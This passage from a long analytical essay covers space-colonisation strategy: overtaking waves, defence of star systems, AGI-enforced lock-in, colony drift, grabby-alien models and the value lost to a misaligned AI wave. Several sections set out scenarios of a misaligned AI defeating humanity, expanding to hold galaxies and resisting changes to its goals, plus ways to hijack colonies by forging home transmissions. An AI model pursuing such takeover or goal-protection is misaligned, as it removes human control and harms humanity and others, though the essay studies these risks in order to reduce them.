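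They do find one situation in which patience pays. Suppose that a civilisation has used up every difference within its own matter, so that everything it owns is at a single temperature T_R. The only difference left is the one between that matter and the colder sky, at temperature T. If the matter has heat capacity C, the number of bits it can still erase is

N = (C ÷ k ln 2) × (β − 1 − ln β), where β = T_R/T.

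If the civilisation acts when its matter is twice as hot as the sky, the bracket is 0.31. If it insulates its matter and waits until the sky is a thousand times colder than the matter, the bracket is 992, so it can erase more than 3,000 times as many bits. If it instead uses each small drop in the sky's temperature as it happens, it gains almost nothing beyond the first 0.31. At this stage, Sandberg and colleagues are right that the civilisation should wait.

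But a civilisation would still be far from that point even with its own matter all at one temperature, because it could build a large insulated box, trap some of the background radiation and use that as a new cold store. Bennett and colleagues conclude that until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted the differences within it, it has no reason to wait. They add that their model leaves out some features of the real universe, such as the limited number of light particles available to carry heat away, and that these might undermine both sides' conclusions.

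Bennett and colleagues' objection to the 10³⁰ figure looks sound, because it follows from the same physics as Landauer's principle. An early start does not by itself lose a factor of 10³⁰. But careless use can still waste a lot. A civilisation whose computers radiate heat into space at room temperature gets about a hundredth of the erasures it would get by releasing the same heat at the temperature of today's sky, and it cannot recover the difference later. Bennett and colleagues also point out that computers waste more negentropy per step when they run faster. A first wave that ran its computers fast and hot would therefore lose resources, even if sleeping for a trillion years would gain nothing.

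The correction also gives colonisers a stronger motive to take territory. In the original argument, a patient civilisation could do more with one supercluster in the far future than with the whole reachable universe now, so it had little need to go far. If Bennett and colleagues are right, waiting is no substitute for having more matter. They argue that the cooling of the sky is another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including cold, inert matter that would otherwise be useless but can hold trapped radiation.

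## Could a later wave overtake the first or take its territory?

An agent benefits from more matter only if it reaches that matter before its rivals and keeps it. Hanson's model and the story of the Locusts both assume that whoever reaches a place first owns it. But faster ships might pass the first wave and claim what lies ahead of it, or somebody might take settled systems by force. Even owners who lose nothing to outsiders might stop wanting what their founders wanted.

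### How much of a head start can speed make up?

Suppose one wave sets out at speed v₁ and another follows after a delay d, at a higher speed v₂. The later wave gets to a star at distance L first if

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂).

The right-hand side is the difference between the two travel times, so it grows in proportion to the distance. The table gives the delay that produces a tie, ignoring the expansion of space:

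| Distance (light-years) | 0.9*c* chasing 0.5*c* | 0.99*c* chasing 0.98*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 years | 38 days |
| 100,000 (about the width of the Milky Way) | 89,000 years | 1,030 years |
| 2.5 million (Andromeda) | 2.2 million years | 26,000 years |
| 1 billion | 890 million years | 10 million years |

A faster wave that starts later therefore loses the nearby territory but takes the distant territory. If a wave at 0.5*c* has a century's lead over one at 0.9*c*, it stays ahead for the first 112 light-years. At the density Sandberg uses, 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, a sphere of that radius contains about 24,000 stars, or one in ten million of those in the Milky Way. If the two waves travel at 0.98*c* and 0.99*c*, the slower one stays ahead for 9,700 light-years with the same lead.

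Leaving early can even be a mistake. Sandberg cites Kennedy's "wait calculation", which finds the departure date that gives the earliest arrival when ships keep improving. Suppose a star is ten light-years away, ships now travel at 0.01*c*, and engineers double that speed every century. A ship that leaves today arrives in 1,000 years. The best time to leave is when the trip has shortened to the doubling time divided by ln 2, or 144 years. That happens 279 years from now, so the ship arrives about 424 years from now. It overtakes every ship that left earlier and arrives before any that leaves later.

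Speeds can't keep doubling near the speed of light, but on long trips even tiny improvements can let a later launch overtake an earlier one. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. He suggests that rational competitors might therefore all wait until their technology stops improving.

The richer group would then win, because it could send probes of the same mass to the same targets as its rival and spend its extra resources on speed. With four times the energy per probe, for instance, its probes could travel at 0.96*c* instead of its rival's 0.8*c* and would reach Andromeda half a million years earlier. The poorer group could match that speed by aiming at a quarter as many targets, or reach a few targets first by choosing even fewer. But if the richer group found out, it could concentrate its energy on the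 same targets. Weaker groups therefore have a reason to launch early and in secret, even with worse ships, which fits Olson's expectation that small, secretive groups will go first.

### Getting richer on the way

A poorer group could also gather resources before making its long trip. In Sandberg's example, the richer group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and flies directly to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83*c*, arriving after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55*c*, so a direct flight would take 361 years. But if the rival first collects and pools resources from stars near home, it can fly faster and arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend between seven and forty years gathering, because any longer gives the richer group too much of a lead.

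These figures leave out the time needed to put a newly reached star to use. Sandberg says a long set-up time could make the strategy fail, and in this race it does. He and Armstrong had earlier estimated that time at about 40 years. Even a probe travelling at the speed of light would need 200 years for the trip, so a rival that spent 40 years setting up could at best tie. Over two million light-years, 40 years hardly matters, and a short detour for resources is well worth it.

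Sandberg calls the direct flight a major strategic mistake by the richer group, which could have used its faster probes to take the nearby stars first and then launched from them. A first wave could also launch from the territory it already has, even if it left home with slow ships.

The first wave's colonies could receive better ship designs by radio. Forethought suggests that arriving spacecraft could build a radio telescope array to receive further instructions, which could include a new engine design. Suppose the founder of the 0.5*c* wave with a century's lead learns how to build 0.9*c* ships in year 100, just as the rival launches its own. A colony 60 light-years out would be founded in year 120 and have its industry running by year 160, when the design arrives. If the colony can launch the new ships at once, they leave nearly seven years before the rival passes. The first wave then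 stays ahead, at least until the rival improves its ships again. If the rival keeps its design secret, though, the first wave loses everything beyond 112 light-years.

### Getting beyond pursuit

Sandberg notes that colonisers can also put themselves permanently out of a rival's reach by settling galaxies that have already passed beyond the rival's horizon, and that even a slower group can do this with enough of a head start.

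By Ord's figures, if both waves travel close to the speed of light, one that starts a million years later can't reach three or four million of the galaxies that the first can, though that is a tiny share of the total.

Slow colonisers need a very long lead to get beyond the reach of faster ships that leave home later. In the standard cosmology, for about the first 19 billion years of a wave travelling at a steady 0.5*c*, a fast enough ship from home could still get to every system the wave had settled. After that, the wave starts to arrive at galaxies that even light leaving home at that moment could never reach.

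### Would conquest pay?

Once others have claimed every star system within range, a latecomer can gain territory only by conquest or trade. A situation is *defence-dominant* when holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Forethought argues that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, the first division of them could last indefinitely. Owners might later trade systems or give some away, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one. A finders-keepers rule would preserve the advantage of whoever had the most power when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

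An attacker with ample resources to conquer a system may still end up worse off for doing so. Suppose the system is worth V to both sides, and the attacker has to spend k times as much as the defender to win. A defender willing to spend nearly V can make the attacker spend nearly kV. If k is much above 1, that is more than the system is worth to the attacker.

Values suggested for k, such as 5 or 20, are subjective guesses. Almost any such value makes conquest a bad investment, but whether conquest is possible depends on the exact value. Six neighbours, each with the same resources as the defender, could together overwhelm it if k is 5 but not if k is 20.

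Owners can also threaten to destroy their resources rather than lose them, as Sandberg's argument requires. The threat depends on how quickly they can act. Sandberg assumes that they can turn matter freely into energy. Owners who could only fuse hydrogen might wreck their machines and dump their stored fuel, but the star would keep shining and most of its mass would still be there for the invader.

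The threat of scorched earth also fails against an invader that doesn't want the resources, as Sandberg acknowledges. If the owners were using a star to run billions of suffering digital minds, for example, an invader who attacked to stop this would count a ruined system as a success.

### Why distance helps the defender

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and global problems, examines a case chosen to favour the attacker. Two neighbouring civilisations each control the energy of a whole galaxy and have invented everything useful that can be invented. Neither can travel faster than light or otherwise break known physics. The organisation thinks this leaves only three viable classes of weapon, all of which weaken with distance.

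The fastest weapon is a beam of light, which arrives without warning. But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get here. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after five million years, but a habitat that has changed course at random a few times in that time could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

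Fast projectiles can carry sensors and correct their course, but they arrive after the light from their launch. A defender at distance L from the launch of a projectile with speed v gets a warning of L(1/v − 1/*c*), which is the overtaking formula with light as the faster traveller. For a projectile from Andromeda at 0.9*c*, this is about 280,000 years, if the defender spots the launch. A defender that misses the launch may still see the projectile on its way in. The defender then only has to push it slightly off course, because space is so empty that a near miss usually hits nothing.

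An attacker who wants to use the territory has to send ships that can stop. The ships need their own brakes, and braking is hard to hide from the defender. The invaders then have to build an industry from nothing in a galaxy where the defender has had one for millions of years. People at home would not learn the outcome until more than five million years after the launch.

These advantages shrink as the two sides get closer together. If they are ten light-years apart, the attacker's information is only 20 years out of date when a beam arrives. A projectile at 0.9*c* gives the defender at most 13 months' warning, and one at 0.99*c* gives at most 37 days. A galaxy with a single owner therefore looks very hard to take from outside, while a galaxy divided among thousands of owners could be much less stable.

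### What do critics dispute?

An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes nine objections to the essay behind this line of argument. It concludes that defence probably does dominate between galaxies, but rejects several steps in the essay's argument.

Its biggest objection is that beams spread out as they travel. Light of wavelength λ from an emitter of width D covers a spot with a radius of about 1.22λL/D at distance L. According to the review, the essay relied on emitters about a thousand kilometres wide to hit a target a few hundred kilometres across. At an infrared wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, the spot in Andromeda would be almost 60 million kilometres across.

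According to the review, the emitter would need to be 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres wide, but its own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres at that wavelength, roughly the width of a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the sun. A beam attack is therefore much harder than the essay implied, but the review overstates the required width by a factor of a thousand or more.

The review also argues that deflecting a projectile takes a lot of energy. In its example, pushing a million-tonne projectile aside in the last hour or so of its flight takes about 10²⁰ joules. But at 0.9*c* the same projectile has about 10²⁶ joules of kinetic energy, so launching it takes around a million times more energy than deflecting it. On these numbers, the defender still has a large advantage.

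A more damaging problem is that spreading out into small habitats doesn't reduce a civilisation's waste heat if it uses the same amount of energy, so an attacker already nearby could find the habitats by their heat. Dispersal does protect the civilisation from attackers in another galaxy, who have to aim millions of years ahead.

The review also calls the essay's set-up circular, because it assumes two equal civilisations when real rivals would usually be unequal. The objection is fair, especially for the first wave, because new colonies start with almost nothing.

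### How long is a new colony vulnerable?

A newly landed probe is a few grams or tonnes of machinery with no industry. If it takes 40 years to build one, anyone who arrives in that time can compete for the system on nearly equal terms, and may bring better equipment.

Suppose two waves leave home together, one at 0.98*c* and the other at 0.99*c*. By the overtaking formula, the faster wave's lead reaches 40 years only after 3,900 light-years, so at any closer star the slower wave arrives before the faster one has finished building. With speeds of 0.5*c* and 0.9*c*, the contested region extends only 45 light-years from home. The most serious fighting would therefore be near home, between groups with similar ships.

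After a few decades, a colony could have the entire output of its star, so a group that started a million years later would find systems like this everywhere it went. It could still overwhelm a few of them by bringing the resources of a thousand stars against one, but it would have to move those resources across interstellar distances, and neighbouring systems might help the defender. On balance, the first colonisers seem to have much more to fear from rivals close behind them than from groups that start much later.

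There are exceptions. The police probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would hold a galaxy without developing it, so a latecomer might have to defeat only a small garrison. Colonists who strip a system and move on, as in Hanson's model, leave nobody to defend it.

New inventions could also change the balance between attack and defence. Forethought points out that castles and trenches once favoured defenders, until attackers found ways to overcome them. But it argues that a civilisation that had already discovered everything useful would face no such surprises. A first wave would therefore be least secure early on, since colonisers could launch long before they had made all those discoveries.

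### Could the owners' goals stay the same?

Even if outsiders can't take the territory, its owners might change their goals. Past rulers never kept their goals in force for long. Forethought attributes this partly to limited technology, which left rulers unable to avoid death, determine the next generation's values, or build institutions that would reliably represent them after they died.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, could remove these limits. In Forethought's summary, a dominant power writes a constitution of any complexity, then builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. The power gives the AGI control of the police and the military, and stores copies of it in many places so that no single disaster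 can destroy them all.

An AGI that keeps learning may gradually change. The rulers can guard against this by reloading the original and having it check whether its successors still follow the constitution. Forethought compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two powers that distrust each other could use a similar method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

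The copies can correct one another's errors, as the Eudaimonians' probes would. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and that a machine checks them against the majority once a year. A single copy would probably not last much beyond a million years. With three copies, the chance that the majority is ever wrong over ten billion years is about 3 per cent. With five, it is about one in ten million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A design flaw shared by all the copies would break that assumption.

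The founders could also choose who lives under the constitution. Forethought expects that most future beings will be AIs and that designers will be able to choose those AIs' preferences. A ruler would not need to monitor a population it had designed to agree with it. Individuals might also make their own views permanent. Forethought's example is a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith.

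None of this has to be in place at the start. Forethought describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty, and so on. Thirty doublings would take it past ten billion years. But the process works only if the risk keeps falling. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of failure, the government has about a one-in-five chance of surviving all thirty. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every round, the chance is about 81 per cent.

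The weak point of this argument is interpretation. Error correction can preserve the words of a rule, and even the mind that first interpreted it, but situations will still arise that nobody considered when building that mind. Suppose the constitution protects "people", and a million years later some minds routinely merge and split. The original AGI can decide how the rule applies to them, and every copy will decide the same way, but its makers might have wanted something quite different, and the decision could become permanent.

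An AI that colonises space for its own purposes has an easier task than human founders do. It can send copies of itself, so it doesn't need to write down what it wants and hope another mind understands. If it is misaligned, its copies will probably be misaligned too.

### What if the colonies drift apart?

Most of this reasoning works best for a civilisation in one place. Colonies 10,000 light-years from home would wait 20,000 years for an answer to any question they sent. They would have to handle new situations by themselves, and colonies with different experiences could come to interpret the same instructions differently. They might also compete with their neighbours, which would put pressure on any goal that made competing harder.

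With so many colonies, even rare failures are likely to happen somewhere. If each of 250 billion settled stars had a one-in-a-million chance of turning hostile at some point, about 250,000 would. How bad this would be depends on the balance between attack and defence. If settled systems are easy to defend, the hostile colonies would keep only a millionth of the stars, but nobody else could remove them, and what they did there could still be terrible.

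Drift at the frontier is more dangerous because unclaimed territory lies ahead. If one of a thousand colonies sharing the frontier abandons the founders' goals, and its ships are no faster than the others', its descendants get roughly a thousandth of what lies beyond.

A later wave with faster ships has the same advantage as the Locusts. Suppose a colony 50 light-years from home immediately sends out its own wave, 1 per cent faster than the parent wave. Ignoring the time spent building, the colony's wave arrives first everywhere directly ahead of it, and also beyond about 10,000 light-years on the far side of home. A wave sent by people with excellent goals could therefore lose nearly all of its future territory to one of its early colonies.

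Colonists in the parent wave could respond, since radio warnings would travel faster than either wave. If they had been expanding slowly by choice, perhaps to keep more of their resources, they could speed up. A colony that turned hostile 10,000 light-years from home would also be less of a threat, because with the same 1 per cent advantage it would have to travel two million light-years to overtake the parent wave on the far side. The founders therefore need to be most careful with the earliest colonies, which are also the easiest to supervise.

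Drift offers little hope if the first wave is misaligned from the start. It would make the wave's goals less permanent, but nothing in the process pushes them towards what humanity would endorse on reflection. Colonies that stopped making paperclips might start making something equally worthless. For their goals to improve, colonists would have to recognise better ones and be willing to adopt them, and a founder who cared about its own goals would have built them to resist such a change.

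Founders who expect to learn more might design their colonies to accept corrections by radio. They could then fix mistakes or pass on better moral ideas, although the messages would take billions of years to reach the most distant colonies. But anyone who captured the home transmitter, or learned to forge its messages, could redirect every colony that still obeyed them and take the first wave's territory without fighting.

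## Would other civilisations take the same galaxies anyway?

A misaligned wave that keeps its territory does harm only to the extent that someone else would have made better use of the galaxies. That could be humans, aliens, or an intelligent species that might evolve on Earth after us. Whether aliens would come depends on how often expansionist civilisations (*expanders*) appear. Nobody has seen one, and the main evidence about how often they appear is that we exist, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in a galaxy that looks untouched.

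### How expanders fill space

Olson's cosmological model assumes that expanders appear at random places and that each then fills a growing sphere. Bubbles in boiling water spread in much the same way, and Olson took his formula from physicists who had studied how bubbles of a new phase could grow through the early universe. If all waves travel at the same speed, the formula in Olson (2020), *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, is

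g(t) = e^(−αv³s(t)).

The symbols mean:

- g(t) is the share of space that no expander has reached by time t.
- v is the speed of the waves as a fraction of the speed of light.
- α is the number of expanders that appear per cubic billion light-years of comoving volume, per billion years, when conditions are at their most favourable.
- s(t) = ∫ F(t′)V(t′,t) dt′, added up over every starting date t′ before t. F(t′) compares conditions at t′ with the best there will ever be, and is close to zero in the early universe, because planets have to form and life has to evolve. V(t′,t) is the comoving volume that a wave starting at t′ would have filled by t if it travelled at the speed of light.

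The exponent αv³s is the average number of waves that would have reached any given place. If random events happen m times on average, the chance that none happens is e^(−m), which gives the formula. The average includes waves that would start inside territory already claimed, but they don't change the result, because that territory counts as claimed either way.

On Olson's assumptions, s is about 1,268 today and about 208,000 in the infinite future. Suppose that waves travel at 0.5*c* and that α is 0.001, or one new expander per thousand cubic billion light-years every billion years. Today's exponent is 0.001 × 0.125 × 1,268 = 0.16, so 85 per cent of space is still free. In the infinite future the exponent is 26, and practically nothing is free. Other values of α, at the same speed, give:

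| α | Claimed today | Never claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 1.6% | 7% |
| 0.001 | 15% | almost none |
| 0.01 | 80% | almost none |

We can therefore infer little about the distant future from an untouched Milky Way. At α = 0.001, most galaxies are still untouched, but expanders will eventually take nearly all of them. The share of space they fill also depends on v³, so waves that travel ten times slower must be a thousand times more common to fill the same share.

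Crowding also limits how much a wave from Earth could take. In one of Olson's earlier scenarios, with waves at 0.5*c* and an appearance rate of about 0.01, a civilisation that starts today ends up with 0.31 cubic billion light-years on average, whereas it could get about 2,500 if it were alone. A very early civilisation can expect several hundred times as much as one that starts now.

Sandberg gives a quicker estimate in *Space races*. If there are λ expanders per unit of volume, their spheres begin to overlap after about

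0.5λ^(−1/3)/c.

The factor λ^(−1/3) is the typical distance between expanders. With one expander per cubic billion light-years, overlap begins after about 500 million years. With one in a volume the size of the reachable universe, the rule gives 13 billion years, but it ignores the expansion of space, which would lengthen this to around 30 billion. Expanders that rare would hardly overlap.

### What our own existence says about α

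Philosophers disagree about how to use our existence as evidence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were a random draw from all civilisations like ours. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should favour theories on which there are more observers in exactly our situation.

Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, used self-sampling to estimate α. Expanders stop new civilisations from arising in the galaxies they fill, so a higher α means that fewer civilisations like ours can appear late. Olson assumed that humanity arrived at the average date, or one or two standard deviations late, and calculated the α that each assumption implied. He did this for nine expansion speeds and three histories of life in the universe, which gave 81 cases. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million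 light-years away before they could expect to see one civilisation that had taken over its galaxy. The largest search he cites covered about 100,000 nearby galaxies, so its failure to find such a civilisation is no evidence against expanders of this kind.

In his 2020 paper, Olson uses self-indication instead. He first gives every order of magnitude of α the same probability. He then multiplies by α, because more expanders presumably means more civilisations at our stage, and by g(today), because we could only have appeared in unclaimed space. The factor of α rules out very low values, and g(today) rules out very high ones. The resulting average is α = 1/(v³s), or about 0.006 at 0.5*c*.

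Most of the astrophysics then cancels. The chance that at least one expander is visible somewhere in the sky is 1 − v³, which is 88 per cent at 0.5*c*, 49 per cent at 0.8*c* and 3 per cent at 0.99*c*. Fast waves are hard to see because they arrive soon after the light that would have given them away. If a complete survey of the sky found nobody, the share of space that Olson would expect to stay empty forever is

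s(today) ÷ [s(today) + v³s(∞)].

That is less than 5 per cent at 0.5*c*. At 0.1*c* it is 86 per cent.

These answers are very definite for so little evidence, and Olson distrusts them for that reason. In his model, someone who starts out uncertain of α by a hundred orders of magnitude ends up uncertain by about three. He calls self-indication the weakest link in his argument. In one thought experiment, a "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts self-indication keeps betting that the universe is full of life, however much experimental evidence there is against it.

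Self-indication also bears on whether a wave from Earth will ever start. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival and travel speed*, Olson and Ord (2021) work out how a survey of the sky should change estimates of q, the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand. If few such civilisations expand, many more of them can exist in untouched galaxies. With the kind of starting probabilities Olson uses, this multiplies the weight given to each value of q by 1/q, so a value of one in a thousand gains a factor of ten relative to one in a hundred. Anyone who uses self-indication to predict that aliens will fill the universe should therefore also become more doubtful that anyone from Earth will compete with them.

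### Are we early?

The best-known model of this kind comes from Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Their expanders, which people usually call *grabby aliens*, change how their territory looks and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. The model has three parameters:

- The first is a power, n, the number of *hard steps* on the way to advanced life. A hard step is a transition so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that all n have happened by time t rises as tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the timing of major transitions in the history of life on Earth, with six as a middle value.
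- The second is a constant that sets how often expanders appear. To estimate it, they assume that today's date is a typical one for an expander to be born.
- The third is the speed of expansion. They infer that it is a large fraction of the speed of light, because slower aliens would have left big, visible patches in our sky.

They conclude that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe by volume, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years if we expand too. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At Ord's galaxy density, that means neighbouring civilisations would start about half a billion to three billion light-years apart. Even 30 million galaxies is less than 0.2 per cent of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable, so expansion from Earth would run into other civilisations' territory almost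 everywhere.

The argument starts from the claim that humanity is surprisingly early. If advanced life takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce it. The smallest stars shine for trillions of years, and if their planets stay habitable that long, nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would explain why we are here now, because civilisations like ours would have to appear before grabby aliens fill the universe.

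Our early arrival may not need explaining, however. In Olson (2015), *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, humanity arrives only slightly before the average date even without expanders, because Olson assumes that intelligent life evolves only on planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. The result therefore depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support complex life, which Olson describes as controversial. Being early is also puzzling only to people who expect us to be typical of all the civilisations that will ever exist, and people who use self-indication don't expect that.

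Still, the two approaches give surprisingly similar results. Under self-indication, Olson's formula implies that expanders have claimed half of space today on average, close to Hanson and colleagues' figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both approaches treat our own existence as informative about how many other civilisations there are, and we have no observations of aliens to check either against.

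### Or is there nobody else?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that people expect aliens mainly because they multiply best guesses. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and the best guess for each is 0.1. A galaxy with 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and it would be almost impossible for it to have none. If we instead know only that each factor lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is still 100, but the chance that the galaxy is empty is more than one in five, because a few very low factors can make the product tiny.

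The real uncertainties are much wider than this, above all for the origin of life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord account for them, and for the fact that nobody has seen any aliens, and put the chance that we are alone at 53 to 99.6 per cent for the Milky Way and 39 to 85 per cent for the observable universe. The observable universe is about the right region to consider, since two colonisation waves that both leave today could never meet if they started more than 33 billion light-years apart.

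Ord has since said he thinks we are probably alone in the part of the universe we can affect. The self-indication assumption strongly favours a crowded universe, because it multiplies the probability of such a universe by the number of civilisations like ours it contains. Until philosophers settle whether this weighting is legitimate, it seems reasonable to take both possibilities seriously.

### Who would take over after human extinction?

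Forethought's essay on lock-in argues that human extinction would be less bad than people usually assume, because another species or aliens might settle our part of the universe instead. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop technology in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will stay habitable. If that didn't happen, it gives about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are one in two, there is a one in four chance that nobody settles it. So if the replacements would be just as good as humans, the expected loss from extinction is 75 per cent smaller than it would be with no replacements.

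These are guesses, and changing them changes the conclusion a lot. In a 2023 comment quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill said one could reasonably put both chances at 90 per cent, which would make the loss from extinction only 1 per cent of the usual figure. Someone who agrees with Ord that we are probably alone would have to rely mostly on a successor from Earth. The wait alone would do little damage, since even a delay of 100 million years puts only about 2 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range.

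The discount does not apply to a misaligned wave from Earth, because such a wave removes the replacements. An AI that had defeated humanity would be unlikely to let a rival species evolve on its home planet, supposing it left the planet in one piece. Its probes would also reach galaxies long before most aliens could, and they would then hold them. Using Forethought's guesses, and counting only the galaxies that a wave from Earth would win, the cases compare like this:

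| What happens on Earth | Chance of a successor from Earth | Chance that aliens settle | Chance that somebody else gets the galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out, other mammals survive | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| All complex life dies out | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| An AI takes over and never leaves | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| An AI takes over and expands | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If no aliens would take humanity's place, extinction and a worthless wave would be equally bad, since the galaxies would go without anything of value either way. If aliens would, the wave is much worse, because it also keeps them out. It loses four times as much value as extinction on Forethought's figures, and a hundred times as much on MacAskill's 90 per cent figures. So the more confident somebody is that aliens would replace humanity, the more they should worry about an AI that would stop them.

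A galaxy left for aliens could still go to owners who hold their builders' values, because aliens have their own chance of keeping control of the AI they build. When a commenter suggested roughly that a misaligned AI is just one more alien civilisation, Riché, who has done the most detailed work on these questions, answered that we should think of humanity and aliens as random draws from the civilisations able to expand into space. If half of alien civilisations keep control of their AI, a galaxy left for them has an even chance of going to such owners, whereas one taken by a misaligned AI has no such chance. This leaves open how good the aliens' own values would be.

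### How much would a wave actually displace?

The last row of the table treats a galaxy as either ours to win or not, but the size of the territory also depends on the neighbours. Suppose that Earth and one alien civilisation launch today and that both waves travel at a steady 0.5*c*, so that each can reach 8.25 billion light-years. If neither takes territory from the other, each keeps the places nearer to its own home:

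| Distance between homes (billion light-years) | Share of its range that Earth's wave reaches first | Share of that territory the aliens would otherwise have settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 83% |
| 4 | 68% | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% |

A close neighbouring civilisation would keep Earth's wave out of nearly half its range, and would otherwise have taken most of the galaxies that the wave does take. With neighbours on every side, as in the model by Hanson and colleagues, Earth's wave would take few galaxies, and others would otherwise have taken almost all of those. In an empty universe, it would take every galaxy in its range and displace only our own successors. Aliens limit the damage a misaligned wave can do by reaching most places first, so such a wave would do the most damage, measured in galaxies, if we are alone and humans would otherwise have expanded.

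A wave of colonisation also displaces civilisations that don't exist yet. In Olson's model, expanders prevent new life of our kind from arising in any galaxy they fill, so a wave that crossed billions of light-years could stop a great many species from ever building civilisations. Well-meaning colonists might set some territory aside for them, but a human-led wave that used everything it reached would displace as many as a misaligned one.

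### Does it matter whether Earth expands at all?

In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché (2025) estimates how much of humanity's future territory others would take if humanity never expanded. The best estimate is 84 per cent, and a more cautious one is 64 per cent. The cautious figure comes from a 2019 model by Lukas Finnveden, in which a civilisation like ours gets 5 per cent of its reachable universe, and 36 per cent of that share would go unclaimed without it. Riché got the higher figure by measuring areas on a graph of simulation results that Tristan Cook published in 2022, so its second digit is unreliable.

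These percentages depend on an unusual way of making decisions. An agent following *causal decision theory* considers only what its action causes, while one following *evidential decision theory* considers everything its action is evidence for, including what exact copies of it are doing elsewhere. If the universe is big enough, there are places where atoms are arranged exactly as they are here, and the people there will choose as we do.

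Copies of us matter because a crowded universe has more of them. Suppose we are equally likely to be alone in our reachable region, and would get all of it, or to have many neighbours, and would get 5 per cent. Suppose too that the universe as a whole contains a thousand times as many copies of us in the crowded case. Our choice, made by all the copies, then decides what happens to 50 times as much territory if the universe is crowded. An evidential reasoner should therefore act mostly as though it is crowded, in which case others would take most of what we left.

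The conclusion depends on counting the copies. Without them, on causal decision theory, Riché finds that others would recover at most 50 per cent using Cook's estimates and at most 1 per cent using Finnveden's. The 84 per cent is therefore an average that gives crowded universes extra weight because more copies of us live there, rather than a forecast that aliens will probably take our galaxies. Somebody who accepts it could still believe that we are quite likely alone.

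The estimates need two smaller corrections, one upward and one downward. They leave out any successor that might evolve on Earth, which may stay habitable for another one to two billion years. Aliens might also arrive tens of billions of years after we would have, when many stars have burned out. Riché guesses that this delay would cut the 84 per cent to about 79, but the cut would be close to nothing if the aliens could turn burnt-out stars into energy.

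One reader of *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, an astrobiologist, made the more basic objection that so little is known about the origin of life and of minds that nobody should base large donations on estimates of how many aliens there are. Another replied that distrusting an estimate is no reason to treat the quantity as zero. If we have no idea what aliens would do with the galaxies, we also can't say whether preventing human extinction is good for the universe as a whole. The second reader's logic is stronger, but the astrobiologist is right that the estimates are weak, and a policy that makes sense whether or not aliens exist is safer than one that depends on their existence.

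The same post comes close to that with a proposed "Plan B" for AI safety, which is to make a misaligned AI less likely to colonise space, for instance by giving early systems an active preference against doing so. Developers could remove the preference once they could reliably correct the system. A related post with the same priority is titled *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*. By Forethought's guesses, if an AI took over Earth but stayed there, there would be an even chance that aliens would settle the galaxies it could have taken. If we are alone, the plan gains nothing for those galaxies unless somebody on Earth later regains control, though it would still prevent the AI from filling them with something worse than emptiness.

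It is hard to make the preference hold in an AI that has already gone wrong in other ways. The preference would also have to limit where the AI acts, not just what it cares about.

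## How much value would be lost?

To estimate how much value a misaligned wave would destroy, we need to know both who else might settle the galaxies and how valuable each of four outcomes would be: a wave led by people or successors they chose, a misaligned wave, settlement by aliens, and no settlement at all.

### Four outcomes for the same galaxies

On the scale used here, the best feasible use of a galaxy is worth 100 and an empty galaxy is worth 0, so a negative value means the galaxy would be better empty. A galaxy is worth H if a human-led wave settles it, M if a misaligned wave does, and A if aliens do.

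If the misaligned wave replaces a human-led one, the loss per galaxy is H − M. If nobody else from Earth would have gone, and aliens would have come with probability p, the loss is pA − M. The table uses Forethought's guess that p is about a half. The values of H, M and A are illustrations, not estimates:

| Assumption | H | M | A | Loss if people would have gone | Loss if nobody else from Earth would have gone |
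|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned wave builds nothing of value | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
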